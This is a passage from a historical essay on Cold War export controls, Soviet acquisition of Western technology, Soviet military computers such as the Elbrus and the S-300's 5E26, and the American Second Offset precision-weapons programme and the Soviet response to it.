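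The National Academies suspected that reliance on outdated Western technology, together with the way the Soviet Union organized science, had preserved or even widened the Soviet lag. This is compatible with the East German result, because copying can make factories more productive without improving a country's own research, leaving designers dependent on further theft.

### Did the embargo provoke the theft?

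Soviet technology collection is older than COCOM. The CIA dated it to at least the 1930s, and Weiss mentions successes against German industry in the 1920s. Soviet spies obtained atomic secrets before the embargo began, and Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber. The VPK's effort began to grow in the late 1960s and the KGB created Directorate T in 1970, just as Western governments were loosening their controls. The timing of this expansion, like the earlier history, does not fit the theory that the embargo provoked Soviet collection.

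The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets collected each year were unclassified. Company rules, export controls or other restrictions covered 10 to 20 percent of the unclassified documents, leaving 72,000 to 81,000 a year unrestricted. NASA reports were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and the VPK identified at least 35 scientific conferences in advance as worth attending. In 1972 Soviet agents also tapped American grain dealers' telephone calls before buying a quarter of the US harvest, at a time when the United States was subsidizing grain exports.

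About 76 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials rated most significant were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise restricted. This figure does not by itself show that the embargo drove the theft, because it includes weapon designs, which Western governments would have kept from Moscow even without COCOM. In the late 1970s, Soviet collectors obtained about 700 embargoed dual-use products a year, out of some 6,000 pieces of equipment. Embargoed civilian technology was therefore a small part of what they collected by number, though it included valuable machines for making and testing chips.

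The National Academies estimated that about 70 percent of acquisitions were subject to export controls. The share was much the same in 1976–80 as in the following years, when controls were stricter. This figure must also describe a selected group of acquisitions, since most of the documents were openly available. If tighter controls had driven Soviet agencies to steal what they could no longer buy, the share should have risen. It should have risen somewhat even if their behaviour had not changed, because the West was restricting more goods.

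Saving money is a simpler explanation for the Soviet acquisition of Western technology. In its 1983 estimate, the CIA traced the Soviet strategy to a long-standing belief that using other countries' research was advantageous. Using Western technology in weapons programs cost much less than developing everything at home. The Soviets would have had this motive without an embargo, and it also explains their interest in free documents.

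The embargo affected how Soviet organizations got particular goods. The State Committee for Science and Technology tried open and legal channels first and turned to the intelligence services when these failed. After the West restricted sales of chip-grade silicon around 1980, the Soviet Union went on acquiring it through smugglers. Weiss describes a similar effect after March 1974, when Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful computers, which left Line X to supplement what Soviet engineers could build. Directorate T had existed for four years by then, so the ban did not prompt its creation.

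The National Academies rightly distinguish espionage from smuggling. Export controls do little to prevent the theft of military secrets, and there is little sign that they caused it. But they did give buyers a reason to smuggle, since a buyer who could order a computer openly would not need a front company in South Africa. Without the embargo, Soviet factories could have bought their VAX computers from Digital Equipment, though Soviet engineers would probably have copied them anyway, as they copied the Bryant grinder.

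## How Soviet weapons performed with older electronics

Soviet weapon designers got first choice of the electronics their country made, bought or stole, but Western engineers who took Soviet weapons apart often found types of components that Western firms had abandoned years earlier. The older electronics mattered less in weapons that needed little computing, including several of the best-known Soviet ones.

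### The MiG-25 in Japan

On 6 September 1976, Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko landed a MiG-25 interceptor at Hakodate in northern Japan and sought asylum in the United States. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976), a file of White House papers, includes the Defense Intelligence Agency's preliminary report on the aircraft. The MiG-25's radar used vacuum tubes, which control a current by steering electrons through a sealed bulb. Transistors do the same job but are much smaller and produce far less heat, and by 1976 they had replaced tubes in most Western equipment.

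The aircraft was almost new. The Defense Intelligence Agency dated its manufacture to between December 1975 and March 1976, so Soviet factories were still fitting vacuum tubes to new interceptors. Time's *Intelligence Bonanza or Bust* called the aircraft "in many respects, a clinker" and mistook it for a crude, early version.

The radar, which Microwave Journal's *Got You Covered* identifies as the Smerch-A, weighed more than half a ton. Its main job was to find a high-flying bomber that was trying to jam it. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance because it makes a return trip, while the jammer's noise travels one way and weakens with the square. The range at which the echo overcomes the noise therefore grows with the square root of the radar's power, so quadrupling the power doubles the range. Rough estimates put the Smerch-A's peak power at 600 kilowatts or more. Tubes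 were the practical way to generate that much power, and Western radars used them in their transmitters too.

The more serious weakness was that the radar could not pick out aircraft flying below it, because the ground reflects far more of the signal than an aircraft does. Western engineers were solving this with Doppler processing, which uses the change in an echo's frequency when the target moves. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, an aircraft approaching at 300 metres per second returns an echo 20 kilohertz higher than the echo from the ground beneath it. The difference is two parts in a million, so detecting it requires a very steady transmitter and fine electronic filters. The American inspectors found no Doppler processing in the MiG-25. HistoryNet describes the radar as a pulse-Doppler set, which the inspection contradicts, but agrees that it could not detect anything below about 500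 metres.

The airframe showed the same mixture of crude and advanced work. Its builders had welded much of it from steel, kept titanium for the parts that heated most, and left rough fastenings that added drag. They reused cockpit panels and fittings from the older MiG-21. The aircraft could still fly at 2.83 times the speed of sound while carrying missiles, and at low altitude it was faster than American analysts had estimated. An autopilot could fly it through everything except take-off and landing. The investigators concluded that Soviet designers used sophisticated methods only where simple ones would not work.

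Opinions of the MiG-25 differed because people judged it against different tasks. Japanese experts ranked it among the world's top fighters despite its outdated equipment, according to an Associated Press story in the papers of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Kopp (1992), in *Foxbat and Foxhound*, thought its real combat capability hardly justified the respect it had enjoyed before 1976. Soviet designers had apparently built it to catch the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber that never entered service. It was well suited to that job but poorly suited to stopping low-flying bombers.

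### The S-300 air defense system

The S-300, a mobile system of radars and anti-aircraft missiles, entered service at the end of the 1970s. Its radar followed several targets at once by steering its beam electronically, which required a computer on the battlefield. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow built this computer, the 5E26, from standard integrated circuits. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *5E26 Computer*, it performed 1.5 million operations per second, and factories made about 1,500 of them between 1978 and 1994. The 5E26 was more than three times as fast as the ES-1050, one of the larger early ES EVM mainframes, though designers did not always count operations in the same way.

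A computer that performed about 1.5 million operations a second was fast enough to track aircraft and guide missiles to them. Suppose it follows six aircraft and twelve of its own missiles and updates each track ten times a second. It then makes 180 updates a second and has about 8,300 operations for each. Predicting a target's next position, and correcting the prediction when a new echo arrives, takes perhaps one or two thousand operations. The rest are available for choosing targets, steering missiles and checking for faults.

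Fault checking mattered because Soviet chips failed more often than American ones. When a unit failed, the 5E26 automatically switched to a spare and resumed its calculations. The spare units made the computer bulky, at 2.5 to 4.5 cubic metres, but it travelled by truck, which had enough room for it.

Soviet crews never fired the S-300 at NATO aircraft, so its Cold War reputation rests on tests and specifications. According to published figures, one export version could engage targets flying as low as 25 metres and as fast as 1,300 metres per second. If these figures are right, the Soviet Union could defend against low-flying aircraft from the ground at a time when the MiG-25 could not do so from the air.

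### Elbrus and the defense of Moscow

Missile defense needed much more computing, because a radar had to sort warheads from debris and guide interceptors within minutes. Military Review's *The birth of the Soviet missile defense system. Greatest modular computer*, a popular history in rough translation, cites a late-1960s estimate that the second stage of Moscow's defenses would need 9 to 12 million simple operations per second. That was more than the fastest American computer could perform at the time.

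Lebedev's institute designed the Elbrus family largely for such work. *Soviet Advanced Technology* (Wolcott, 1993), a dissertation based partly on interviews with Soviet designers, describes how the project nearly lost to the BESM-10, a successor to the BESM-6. Nuclear weapon designers wanted the BESM-10 so they could keep their existing programs, while rocket builders wanted the Elbrus. The ministry could not build both because it was converting several of its main factories to the ES EVM, so the armed forces had to choose, despite having the highest priority in the country.

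The Elbrus-1 took 520 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to do an addition and 1,300 to do a multiplication. One processor could therefore perform about 1.6 million operations per second with the mix in COCOM's formula, which is 85 additions to 15 multiplications. Meeting the estimate for Moscow would take six to eight processors sharing the work perfectly. The Elbrus-2 took 141 and 235 nanoseconds, which works out to about 6.4 million operations per second, so two processors would be enough. Both models could in principle have ten processors.

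The CIA reported in 1985 that the factory had turned out five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979. A source familiar with the machines knew of only one with two processors, and all the others had one. CIA analysts suspected that the institute lacked an operating system that could coordinate more. A Soviet scientist said that no Elbrus-2 had come out of production by September 1983.

Moscow's first missile defense, the A-35, began operating in the early 1970s with older transistor computers. Its successor, the A-135, used the Elbrus-2 computer and entered service only in 1995, four years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Money and arms control also contributed to the delay, so the computers cannot explain all of it. Neither system ever faced an attack. From 1974 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to 100 interceptors, too few to stop a full American strike however good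 the computers were. Soviet engineers also gave the interceptors nuclear warheads, so they did not have to hit their targets directly.

### Three computers in one missile

Onboard digital computers guided the long-range missiles that the Soviet Union deployed in the mid-1970s, including the SS-19. The CIA did not give the computers' speed, but guidance needs far less arithmetic than missile defense. The computer reads the missile's gyroscopes and accelerometers many times a second, calculates the missile's position and speed, and adjusts the engines. Apollo's guidance computer, which took astronauts to the Moon in 1969, could do roughly 42,000 additions per second.

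Soviet designers worried more about failure than speed, so they put three computers in each missile where the American Minuteman had one. If two computers produce the same output, the missile can use it even if the third differs. If each computer had a 1 percent chance of failing in flight, independently of the others, the chance of at least two failing would be 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. Individual computers failed in Soviet flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the three-computer system as a whole. By 1985 American firms were using the same arrangement in the F-16's flight controls, although their components were more reliable.

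Triple computers made missiles dependable but did not make them accurate. Accuracy also depended on the gyroscopes, the subject of the dispute over the Bryant grinders, and on the other parts of the guidance system. Designers could compensate for poor accuracy with a more powerful warhead. The distance at which a blast destroys a hardened silo grows with roughly the cube root of the warhead's power, so a warhead that lands twice as far away needs eight times the power. By this rule, a 2.4-megaton warhead landing 400 metres from a silo is as effective as a 300-kiloton warhead landing 200 metres away. The Soviet land-based missiles of the 1970s were generally larger than the Minuteman and carried more powerful warheads.

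### How a weak industry met military needs

The Soviet armed forces needed good computers in small numbers. Production of the 5E26 averaged about 90 a year. The Elbrus factory made five to ten machines a year, close to the average of seven that the American firm Cray delivered. A country with poor factories can build that many if it gives one customer the best of everything. Wellman wrote that the Soviet Union matched Western military technology only through all-out effort on particular projects. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority, low-volume projects, while other users had to wait.

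Military customers also had their own inspectors in the factories, who could reject substandard work. The CIA received a report that the planned civilian and military versions of the Elbrus would differ only in how they were tested. A special military model of the Nairi-4 minicomputer had gold contacts. American manufacturers who examined a Soviet radar found a coloured dot of varnish on every solder joint, apparently left by an inspector who had checked it. This kind of selection is wasteful because other customers get the rejects, but it let the military obtain reliable equipment even though the industry's output was generally unreliable.

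The inspection of that radar was part of a wider study, the CIA's *Comments on Manufacturing Technology and Design Features of Selected Soviet Military Equipment* (1977). It covered two aircraft, four anti-aircraft missile systems and five ground weapons, most of them made since 1966. American manufacturers and military experts examined the equipment but did not judge how well it would perform in combat. They found that each weapon typically did one or two jobs and that its design had hardly changed over its production run. One control van used only three basic types of relay, and some of its equipment drawers were no more than 30 to 40 percent full because the designers had accepted extra bulk to use standard boxes. The Soviet lag was clearest in electronics, and the experts thought it came partly from a real technological gap and partly from a preference for simple designs.

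A computer built for one task could also remain useful for a long time. The 5E89, which processed radar data for air defense, had a ferrite-core memory that held 1,984 numbers, or about 5 kilobytes. Two machines could work together in case one failed. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *5E89 Special-Purpose Computers*, factories stopped making it only in 1992. In other weapons, a soldier did the work of a computer. The operator of an early Sagger anti-tank missile watched it fly and steered it with a joystick, which sent commands through a wire that unwound behind the missile.

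Larger numbers could also make up for lower quality. Two missiles that each hit 60 percent of the time have an 84 percent chance of at least one hit, slightly better than one missile that hits 80 percent of the time, provided that the same fault or countermeasure does not defeat both. This approach requires more missiles, which a government could build if it was willing to take steel and labour from the civilian economy.

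### Where the lag did harm

American analysts seldom found a particular Soviet weapon program that poor computers were delaying. The CIA offered two explanations. Soviet designers may have had a tradition of cautious design that needed little computing power, or they may have limited their designs because they knew what their computers could not do. The CIA thought both were partly true. If so, a list of finished weapons understates how much poor computers hurt Soviet weapons development, because it omits weapons that designers never proposed.

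Airborne radar is the clearest case because engineers were able to examine a MiG-25 directly. A ground radar can be heavy and draw power from a truck, but an aircraft has to carry its radar's filters and processors. According to HistoryNet, Soviet interceptors remained weak against low-flying targets into the 1980s. This weakness made the stolen F-18 radar documents especially valuable to Soviet designers.

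Detecting submarines required even more arithmetic. A sonar with 100 underwater microphones can listen in 100 directions at once by adding their signals together with slightly different delays. At 1,000 samples a second, that takes 100 × 100 × 1,000, or 10 million, additions per second, nearly seven times the rated speed of the 5E26. Searching the results for the faint tones of a propeller or a pump takes further computation. Engineers can do part of the work with fixed analogue circuits, but these are harder to adapt to a new target. A computing lag would therefore have hurt Soviet sonar, though this calculation does not show how well any particular Soviet sonar worked.

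Precision weapons need many small, cheap processors, since each one is destroyed when it is used. The methods that worked for the S-300 failed for these weapons, because picking the best chips from poor batches could not supply enough for tens of thousands of shells and missiles. Soviet industry could build guided missiles, and American experts who took apart a small anti-aircraft missile praised its heat-seeking head. But in late 1984 the CIA still had no firm evidence of a Soviet microprocessor in any specific Soviet weapon, although it expected to find one. The consequences became clearer once the United States linked precision weapons to sensors in strike networks.

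Soviet command networks had to store, search and transmit large amounts of data quickly, but weaknesses in general-purpose computer equipment held them back. Soviet magnetic disks were about ten years behind American ones. The CIA judged that slow disks would severely limit any computer faster than about 5 million operations per second, so buying a better processor would not have helped much. Software for large systems with many users was five to ten years behind. The Soviet Union also had too few experienced programmers with security clearance to finish all its priority military projects on time.

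Unreliable parts were a smaller problem, but they affected nearly all equipment. The 5E67, a transistor computer for missile and air defense that filled four trailers, ran for an average of 1,000 hours between failures, or about six weeks of continuous operation, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Wolcott found that the Elbrus designers built in many features to compensate for poor components.

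### Denying commercial computers to weaken an army

The evidence is strongest where Western engineers handled the equipment, as with the MiG-25, and weakest on how the weapons would have performed in combat. The reported speeds of the military computers come from their designers or from Soviet publications, and the CIA considered the published figures for the Elbrus-1 optimistic. The CIA's assessment of Soviet computing relied on civilian machines, which it assumed were a good guide to military ones. Soviet sources and the CIA could both be wrong in the same direction about a secret computer that neither described.

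Even with these gaps, the priority system makes restricting commercial computing a poor way to weaken an army quickly. Suppose a country obtains 10,000 good chips a year and its armed forces take the first 2,000. An embargo that halves the supply leaves the armed forces with their 2,000 and cuts everyone else from 8,000 to 3,000. The CIA expected the Soviet shortages to follow the same pattern, seriously hindering the modernization of industry while priority projects got their computers. Such an embargo can still weaken the armed forces over decades by slowing the economy that pays for them.

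Denying technology can do more direct harm when a weapon depends on things that only a large commercial industry produces well, such as fast disks, cheap processors in quantity and experienced programmers. Command networks and precision weapons depended on these more than ballistic missiles did, and the CIA expected competition with the West to force the Soviets to use more advanced technology in their weapons. COCOM was only partly responsible for Soviet weakness in these fields, since the weaknesses of Soviet factories would have held the Soviets back in any case.

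The same weapons offer some support for the claim that inferior electronics led Moscow to build more and bigger arms, since larger warheads, powerful radars and extra missiles did compensate for weak computing. But Soviet designers also favored standard parts and simple machinery in tanks and airframes, where a chip shortage did not force them to, and American inspectors could not tell which design choices were preferences and which were necessities. None of the designers' accounts or intelligence reports on these weapons attributes a decision to build more of them to a Western refusal to sell computers.

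## American precision weapons and the Soviet response

Harold Brown, a physicist, became President Carter's Secretary of Defense in January 1977, and William Perry ran weapons development for him. They did not expect NATO to match the Soviet army in numbers, so they developed weapons that used American electronics to offset the Soviet advantage. Export controls were meant to keep the same electronics out of Soviet weapons. If the embargo intensified the arms race, evidence of this is likely to appear in the Soviet reaction to these American weapons.

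### Outnumbered three to one

In a 1997 speech, Perry recalled that the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armored personnel carriers as NATO (*Perry on Precision Strike*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). *The Second Offset*, in the same magazine, reports that Brown remembered reading Soviet military writers who believed they could win a blitzkrieg in Europe. NATO also had little ground to give up while it brought in reinforcements, which several analysts stressed at the time, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*.

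Soviet commanders planned to attack in successive waves, or echelons. Dima Adamsky's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* traces this to the fear of nuclear weapons. Divisions would wait far apart in the rear, so that one strike could not destroy many of them, and would close with the enemy only when the offensive began. The first echelon would break through NATO's line, and the others would advance through the gaps.

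A simple model of combat, devised by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester during the First World War, shows why three to one is so hard to make up. It assumes that every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon. Two sides are then evenly matched when:

a × A² = b × B²

A and B are the numbers of weapons on each side, and a and b are the rates at which each weapon destroys enemy weapons. If B is three times A, each of the defender's weapons has to be nine times as effective as each of the attacker's. If the attackers instead arrive in three separate waves, each as large as the defending force, the defender faces 3 × A² rather than (3A)², and weapons three times as effective are enough. The model ignores the cover and prepared positions that real defenders have, but it still explains why American planners wanted to hold up the later echelons as well as destroy more tanks at the front.

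Perry told Congress that he wanted American forces to see every important target on the battlefield, hit any target they could see and destroy any they could hit. The programs he and Brown backed included stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and precision-guided weapons. Writers later called this effort the Second Offset. Air Force Magazine (2016) counts President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s as the First Offset.

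The history in Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the effort across several administrations, from Nixon's to Reagan's, and the benefits took most of twenty years to arrive. But Aftergood (2017), in *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown*, summarizes an official history that credits Brown's tenure with reversing a decline in defense spending and starting the buildup usually associated with Reagan.

### How Assault Breaker worked

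The clearest example of what Perry wanted was Assault Breaker, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 1978. According to Aviation Week, it was meant to find and destroy second-echelon armor from a distance. It combined an airborne radar, a data link, a ground-launched missile and submunitions, small weapons released by the missile over its target.

The radar, called Pave Mover, flew well behind the front and searched for moving vehicles. It relied on Doppler processing, which the MiG-25's radar had lacked, but tanks are harder to detect this way than aircraft because they move slowly. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a tank approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the echo's frequency by only 667 hertz, a thirtieth of the shift from a fast jet. The radar aircraft's own motion also spreads the echoes from the ground over a range of frequencies.

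Sorting these echoes takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose the processor handles echoes from 1,000 distances, uses 64 radar pulses for each, and repeats the work 20 times a second. The usual method, the fast Fourier transform, needs about 1,900 operations for each set of 64 pulses, or about 38 million operations per second in total. That is about 25 times the rated speed of the computer in the Soviet S-300. The Soviet computer was mounted on a truck, while the American processor had to fit in an aircraft.

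Crews then had to get the target's position to the missile quickly. A column driving at 20 kilometres an hour moves about 1,000 metres during a three-minute missile flight, which could take it outside the area the submunitions could search. The radar kept tracking the column and sent corrections over the data link during the flight. Martin Marietta and Vought built competing missiles. Martin Marietta based its test missile, the T-16, on the Patriot anti-aircraft missile, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

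DARPA tried two kinds of submunition. Avco's Skeet spun as it fell, and when its heat sensor passed over something like a tank engine, it fired a metal slug down through the thin roof armor. General Dynamics built a miniature missile that steered itself into a tank. If one submunition in ten disables a vehicle, an army needs 50,000 of them to stop 5,000 vehicles. Only chips could fit the necessary sensing and calculation into so small a weapon cheaply enough for an army to buy that many.

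DARPA tested the radar, missile and submunitions together at White Sands in New Mexico. Nobody had linked such a system before. In one of the last tests, in 1982, five submunitions hit five stationary tanks. A moving column protected by smoke, decoys and jammers would have been much harder to hit.

The system also fails if any one step fails. With five steps that each work 80 percent of the time, it succeeds 33 percent of the time, and at 95 percent a step it succeeds 77 percent of the time. The armed services never bought Assault Breaker as a single system, but they developed its parts separately. Pave Mover led to the E-8 JSTARS radar aircraft, the missile work to the Army's ATACMS, and the Skeet to an Air Force bomb.

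### Using export controls to protect the lead

In August 1977, Defense Secretary Harold Brown issued an interim policy stating that the Pentagon's main aim in controlling technology exports was to protect America's lead time in military applications. He was following the advice of J. Fred Bucy's panel. According to *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023), the panel worried less about Soviet engineers taking machines apart than about what they would learn from running and maintaining advanced ones.

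Controls could protect only part of the American lead. American journals and budget hearings described the idea behind Assault Breaker, and Soviet agents could steal documents or a few sample chips. The ability to make tens of thousands of reliable processors cheaply was much harder to acquire and depended on production equipment that COCOM restricted.

The American advantage in precision weapons rested less on having the latest chips than on an industry that made good ones in quantity. If a missile takes eight years to go from design to service, its chips are eight years old when troops receive it. By then, a Soviet copy five years behind the newest American chip would be more modern than the chips in the missile. The Pentagon worried about this delay, and in 1980 it started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program to get better chips into weapons sooner.

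Leese, a US Navy officer, treats the embargo and the offset as parts of one campaign under Reagan, in which the embargo weakened Soviet computing and the offset exploited that weakness. The two did reinforce each other in the 1980s, but this account oversimplifies how the policy arose. COCOM was nearly thirty years old when Perry took office, and DARPA finished its main Assault Breaker tests less than two years after Reagan took office.

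### Ogarkov and the military-technical revolution

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov became chief of the Soviet General Staff in January 1977, the same month Brown took over the Pentagon. Soviet theorists were already arguing that electronics would bring the century's third great change in warfare, after mechanization and nuclear missiles. They called such a change a military-technical revolution. Adamsky finds that this discussion began in the mid-1970s, before NATO had settled on striking deep behind the front. A second discussion, about how to counter the new Western weapons, then merged with it.

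Ogarkov made the case publicly in books and articles, which FitzGerald (1987) traces in *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*. In 1982 Ogarkov linked the revolution in military affairs to the rapid growth of nuclear arsenals and the new qualities of conventional weapons. In 1983 he wrote that only the suicidal would gamble on a nuclear first strike, because the victim would always have enough weapons left to retaliate. He also warned against "inertia of thought" in adopting new methods. In a 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Red Star*, he argued that improvements were making conventional weapons "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction".

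His reasoning implied that if neither side could use nuclear weapons without being destroyed, the side with better conventional weapons would have the advantage. The Americans were trying to offset the Soviet lead in numbers.

Soviet officers called a network like Assault Breaker a reconnaissance-strike complex. It joined sensors, long-range precision weapons and automated command so closely that troops could attack a target soon after finding it. A reconnaissance-fire complex did the same over shorter distances. Soviet journals described both as American ideas, and the Soviet military dictionary labelled the term foreign. American specialists, however, thought the concept was purely Soviet. Adamsky reports that Soviet analysts who studied Assault Breaker gave the US military more credit than it deserved, because they saw the system as the start of a new kind of war, while NATO mostly saw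 it as a better way to hit the second echelon.

The General Staff rehearsed its ideas in large exercises from 1980 to 1984. One answer to American deep strikes was the operational maneuver group, a force of tank divisions that would break into NATO's rear early in a war, before Western missiles could hit it while it waited in a later echelon. From 1984 Soviet forces also practised defense in full-scale maneuvers, because precision weapons now let a defender strike an attacker who was still assembling.

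Adamsky concludes that the Soviet Union understood the revolution better than the West but never carried it out. He supports the first claim with a close reading of Soviet journals, including secret ones. Such journals are a risky guide to what officers believed about the enemy because, as FitzGerald points out, Soviet writers often used "U.S. doctrine" as cover for discussing their own. An article that praised American reconnaissance-strike systems might have been an accurate assessment, or a general might have been using it to seek funding.

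### What Ogarkov told Leslie Gelb

The most quoted evidence that Soviet commanders thought they had lost the technological contest is a conversation with Ogarkov reported by Leslie Gelb, a *New York Times* journalist who had been an official under Carter. Gelb's earliest known published account is a column in the newspaper in August 1992, about nine years after the conversation. As Leese quotes it, Ogarkov said the Soviet Union could not equal the quality of American arms for a generation or two. He said American children played with computers before they started school, while his own ministry did not have one in every office. He concluded that Moscow could not catch up "until we have an economic revolution", and wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

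*Science Depends on Freedom* excerpts an interview for CNN's series *Cold War* in which Gelb told the story again. In this version the children are three years old, and Ogarkov adds that Soviet leaders feared computers would make them lose political control. In 2011 Gelb dated the meeting to March 1983 and called it mostly off the record. The version in RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011) ends with a new line: "The Cold War is over, and you have won."

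The final line is the least trustworthy part of the story, because it appeared 28 years after the meeting and is much more striking than the original. The core is more believable. The earlier versions contain the same two points: modern weapons depended on computers, and the Soviet system stood in the way. Ogarkov made the first point repeatedly in his published work, but he would hardly have published the second. He was still alive in 1992 and is not known to have denied the story, though he may never have seen the column.

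If Gelb remembered correctly, the remark is evidence against giving the embargo much credit. Ogarkov blamed a society that could not let people use computers freely. He did not mention Western refusals to sell computers in either of the earlier versions.

### Did Moscow speed up the race?

Soviet officers clearly reacted to American precision weapons by changing their exercises, plans and formations. An intensified arms race should also have raised Soviet military spending. Published Soviet budgets were nearly worthless, so the CIA counted weapons and troops, estimated what each would cost and added up the total. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet national output that went to the military, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. It did so because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost far more rubles to make than it had assumed, not because it had discovered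 more of them.

A second revision, in 1983, matters more for the arms race. The CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, down from 4 or 5 percent, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. *Gorbachev's Economy* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1988), which reviewed the agency's analyses, described procurement as having levelled off at a high level. The plateau began before Brown and Perry took office, and it continued while DARPA tested Assault Breaker and Ogarkov called for new weapons.

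Other estimates were far higher. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* cites a committee that put the burden at 25 percent of output and the growth in spending at 7 percent a year. Over ten years, 7 percent annual growth roughly doubles spending, while 2 percent raises it by 22 percent. The committee included costs that it said others left out, such as most military research and parts of the space program. The difference matters because a response to new technology would show up first in research, which outsiders could estimate least well.

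Trachtenberg quotes a separate objection from Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who charged in 1990 that the United States had hugely overestimated the Soviet economy for forty years. If he was right, military spending took up a larger share of the Soviet economy than Washington thought, though the spending itself would not have grown any faster. For example, spending of 15 units is 15 percent of an economy of 100 but 25 percent of an economy of 60.

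The Soviet Union could also have been racing to improve its weapons while spending stayed flat. A T-80 tank cost nine times as much to produce as the older T-64, according to Time's *Soviet Union The Big Shake-Up*, so a ministry with a fixed budget could modernize only by buying far fewer tanks. The arms-race claim could also hold if the Soviet response was delayed. Moscow planned procurement in five-year blocks, and a response to weapons tested in 1982 might have had to wait for the plan that began in 1986. The CIA did see modest growth resume in the mid-1980s, before Gorbachev announced cuts in 1989.

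Gorbachev, however, was not trying to speed up the arms race. In July 1985 he reportedly told senior officers in Minsk to conserve resources and outlined a strategy for reducing the defense burden, according to the National Security Archive's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987). Much of the continued production of weapons such as tanks may have been due to older habits rather than a response to Assault Breaker. Hines, who interviewed former Soviet officials for a doctoral thesis, found that the heads of the arms industry had more say than the General Staff in how many weapons the country built.

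Ogarkov's career supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than writers often suggest. He lost his post in September 1984 and took command of the western theater of operations, based in Poland. Many Western analysts thought he was removed for pushing too hard for advanced conventional weapons. FitzGerald found no sign of a dispute over those weapons, since the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and Ogarkov's successor, Sergei Akhromeyev, wrote about them much as Ogarkov did. Adamsky describes a personal and institutional feud with Ustinov, made worse by Ogarkov's opposition to invading Afghanistan and by quarrels over procurement. The two accounts are compatible if everyone agreed that the weapons mattered but disagreed about who should pay for them or reorganize the army around them.

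Ogarkov himself wrote in the mid-1980s that there were not yet enough of the new weapons to transform the armed forces. Adamsky attributes this to a weak economy, leaders unwilling to redirect industry, and Gorbachev's later turn to a defensive doctrine. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces managed to link reconnaissance, command and firepower in only a few local operations.

The Soviet writings that FitzGerald and Adamsky examined responded to American weapons and NATO plans that would have existed without COCOM's embargo, so they do not show that the embargo caused Soviet rearmament. The embargo may have slowed the Soviet response, because a reconnaissance-strike complex needed the computers and mass-produced chips that Western governments were withholding. Reagan's missile defense program, SDI, later raised similar questions about Soviet reactions.

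### The Gulf War

American forces used several products of the Second Offset against Iraq in January and February 1991. Stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad, two prototype JSTARS aircraft tracked Iraqi vehicles, and the Army fired its new ATACMS missiles. After about six weeks of bombing, a 100-hour ground offensive defeated the Iraqi army, which was equipped largely with Soviet weapons.

Some Soviet military scientists saw the war as the revolution that Ogarkov had forecast. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, a former commander of the Warsaw Pact, was more cautious but thought the Soviet armed forces would have to reexamine the quality of their weapons. According to DefenceTalk's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment circulated a study by Andrew Krepinevich in 1992 on whether the Soviet theorists had been right. An account published by CSBA, a Washington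 research institute, reports an apparent consensus that the theorists were right. The office reached this consensus through panels of experts who were largely speculating about the future, so it is better evidence of American opinion than of how a war in Europe would have gone.

The war against Iraq was a poor guide to how a war against the Soviet Union would have gone. The coalition had almost six months to assemble its forces without interference, and it fought in open desert against badly trained troops who soon lost any protection from the air. Soviet forces would have had nuclear weapons, far better pilots and many more jammers. They could also have attacked the airfields and ground stations that the American network depended on.

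The new weapons played a smaller part in the war than television coverage suggested. About nine in ten of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft released were unguided. Aircrews searched for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill, although DARPA had designed Assault Breaker to find moving targets far behind the front. The Army's missiles carried simple bomblets rather than submunitions that could find tanks on their own, so the war never tested the full Assault Breaker concept.

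Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, argued in 1996 that coalition losses were low because of the combination of advanced technology and Iraqi incompetence. Advanced weapons let American troops inflict heavy losses when the Iraqis made mistakes, he wrote, and a more skilled enemy would have made fewer. Sapolsky (2012), in *Contemporary Military Innovation*, still regarded the revolution as unproven against a capable opponent.

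Iraq's defeat is also weak evidence of what the embargo achieved, because Iraq was not a COCOM target and had bought freely from the West. French engineers had built Kari, the computer network that linked its radars, missiles and command posts, and coalition aircraft disabled much of the network within days.

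## Tighter controls after the invasion of Afghanistan

After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States cut back much of the technology trade it had encouraged during détente. The reasoning behind the stricter controls came from the 1976 Bucy panel, whose advice the Pentagon had already adopted under Harold Brown. If export controls slowed Soviet programs, the effect should have grown in the years after the invasion.

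### The case for controlling know-how

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) drew on four groups studying airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Gordon Moore of Intel served on the semiconductor group. All four concluded that a country gains most from design and manufacturing know-how.

The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, with turnkey factories, which a foreign company builds and hands over ready to run, near the top, along with joint ventures and licences that include extensive teaching. It put trade exhibits and simple product sales at the bottom because it thought engineers could rarely work out current production methods by taking a product apart. It therefore wanted officials to judge a finished product by what it could do and give less weight to the buyer's promises about its use.

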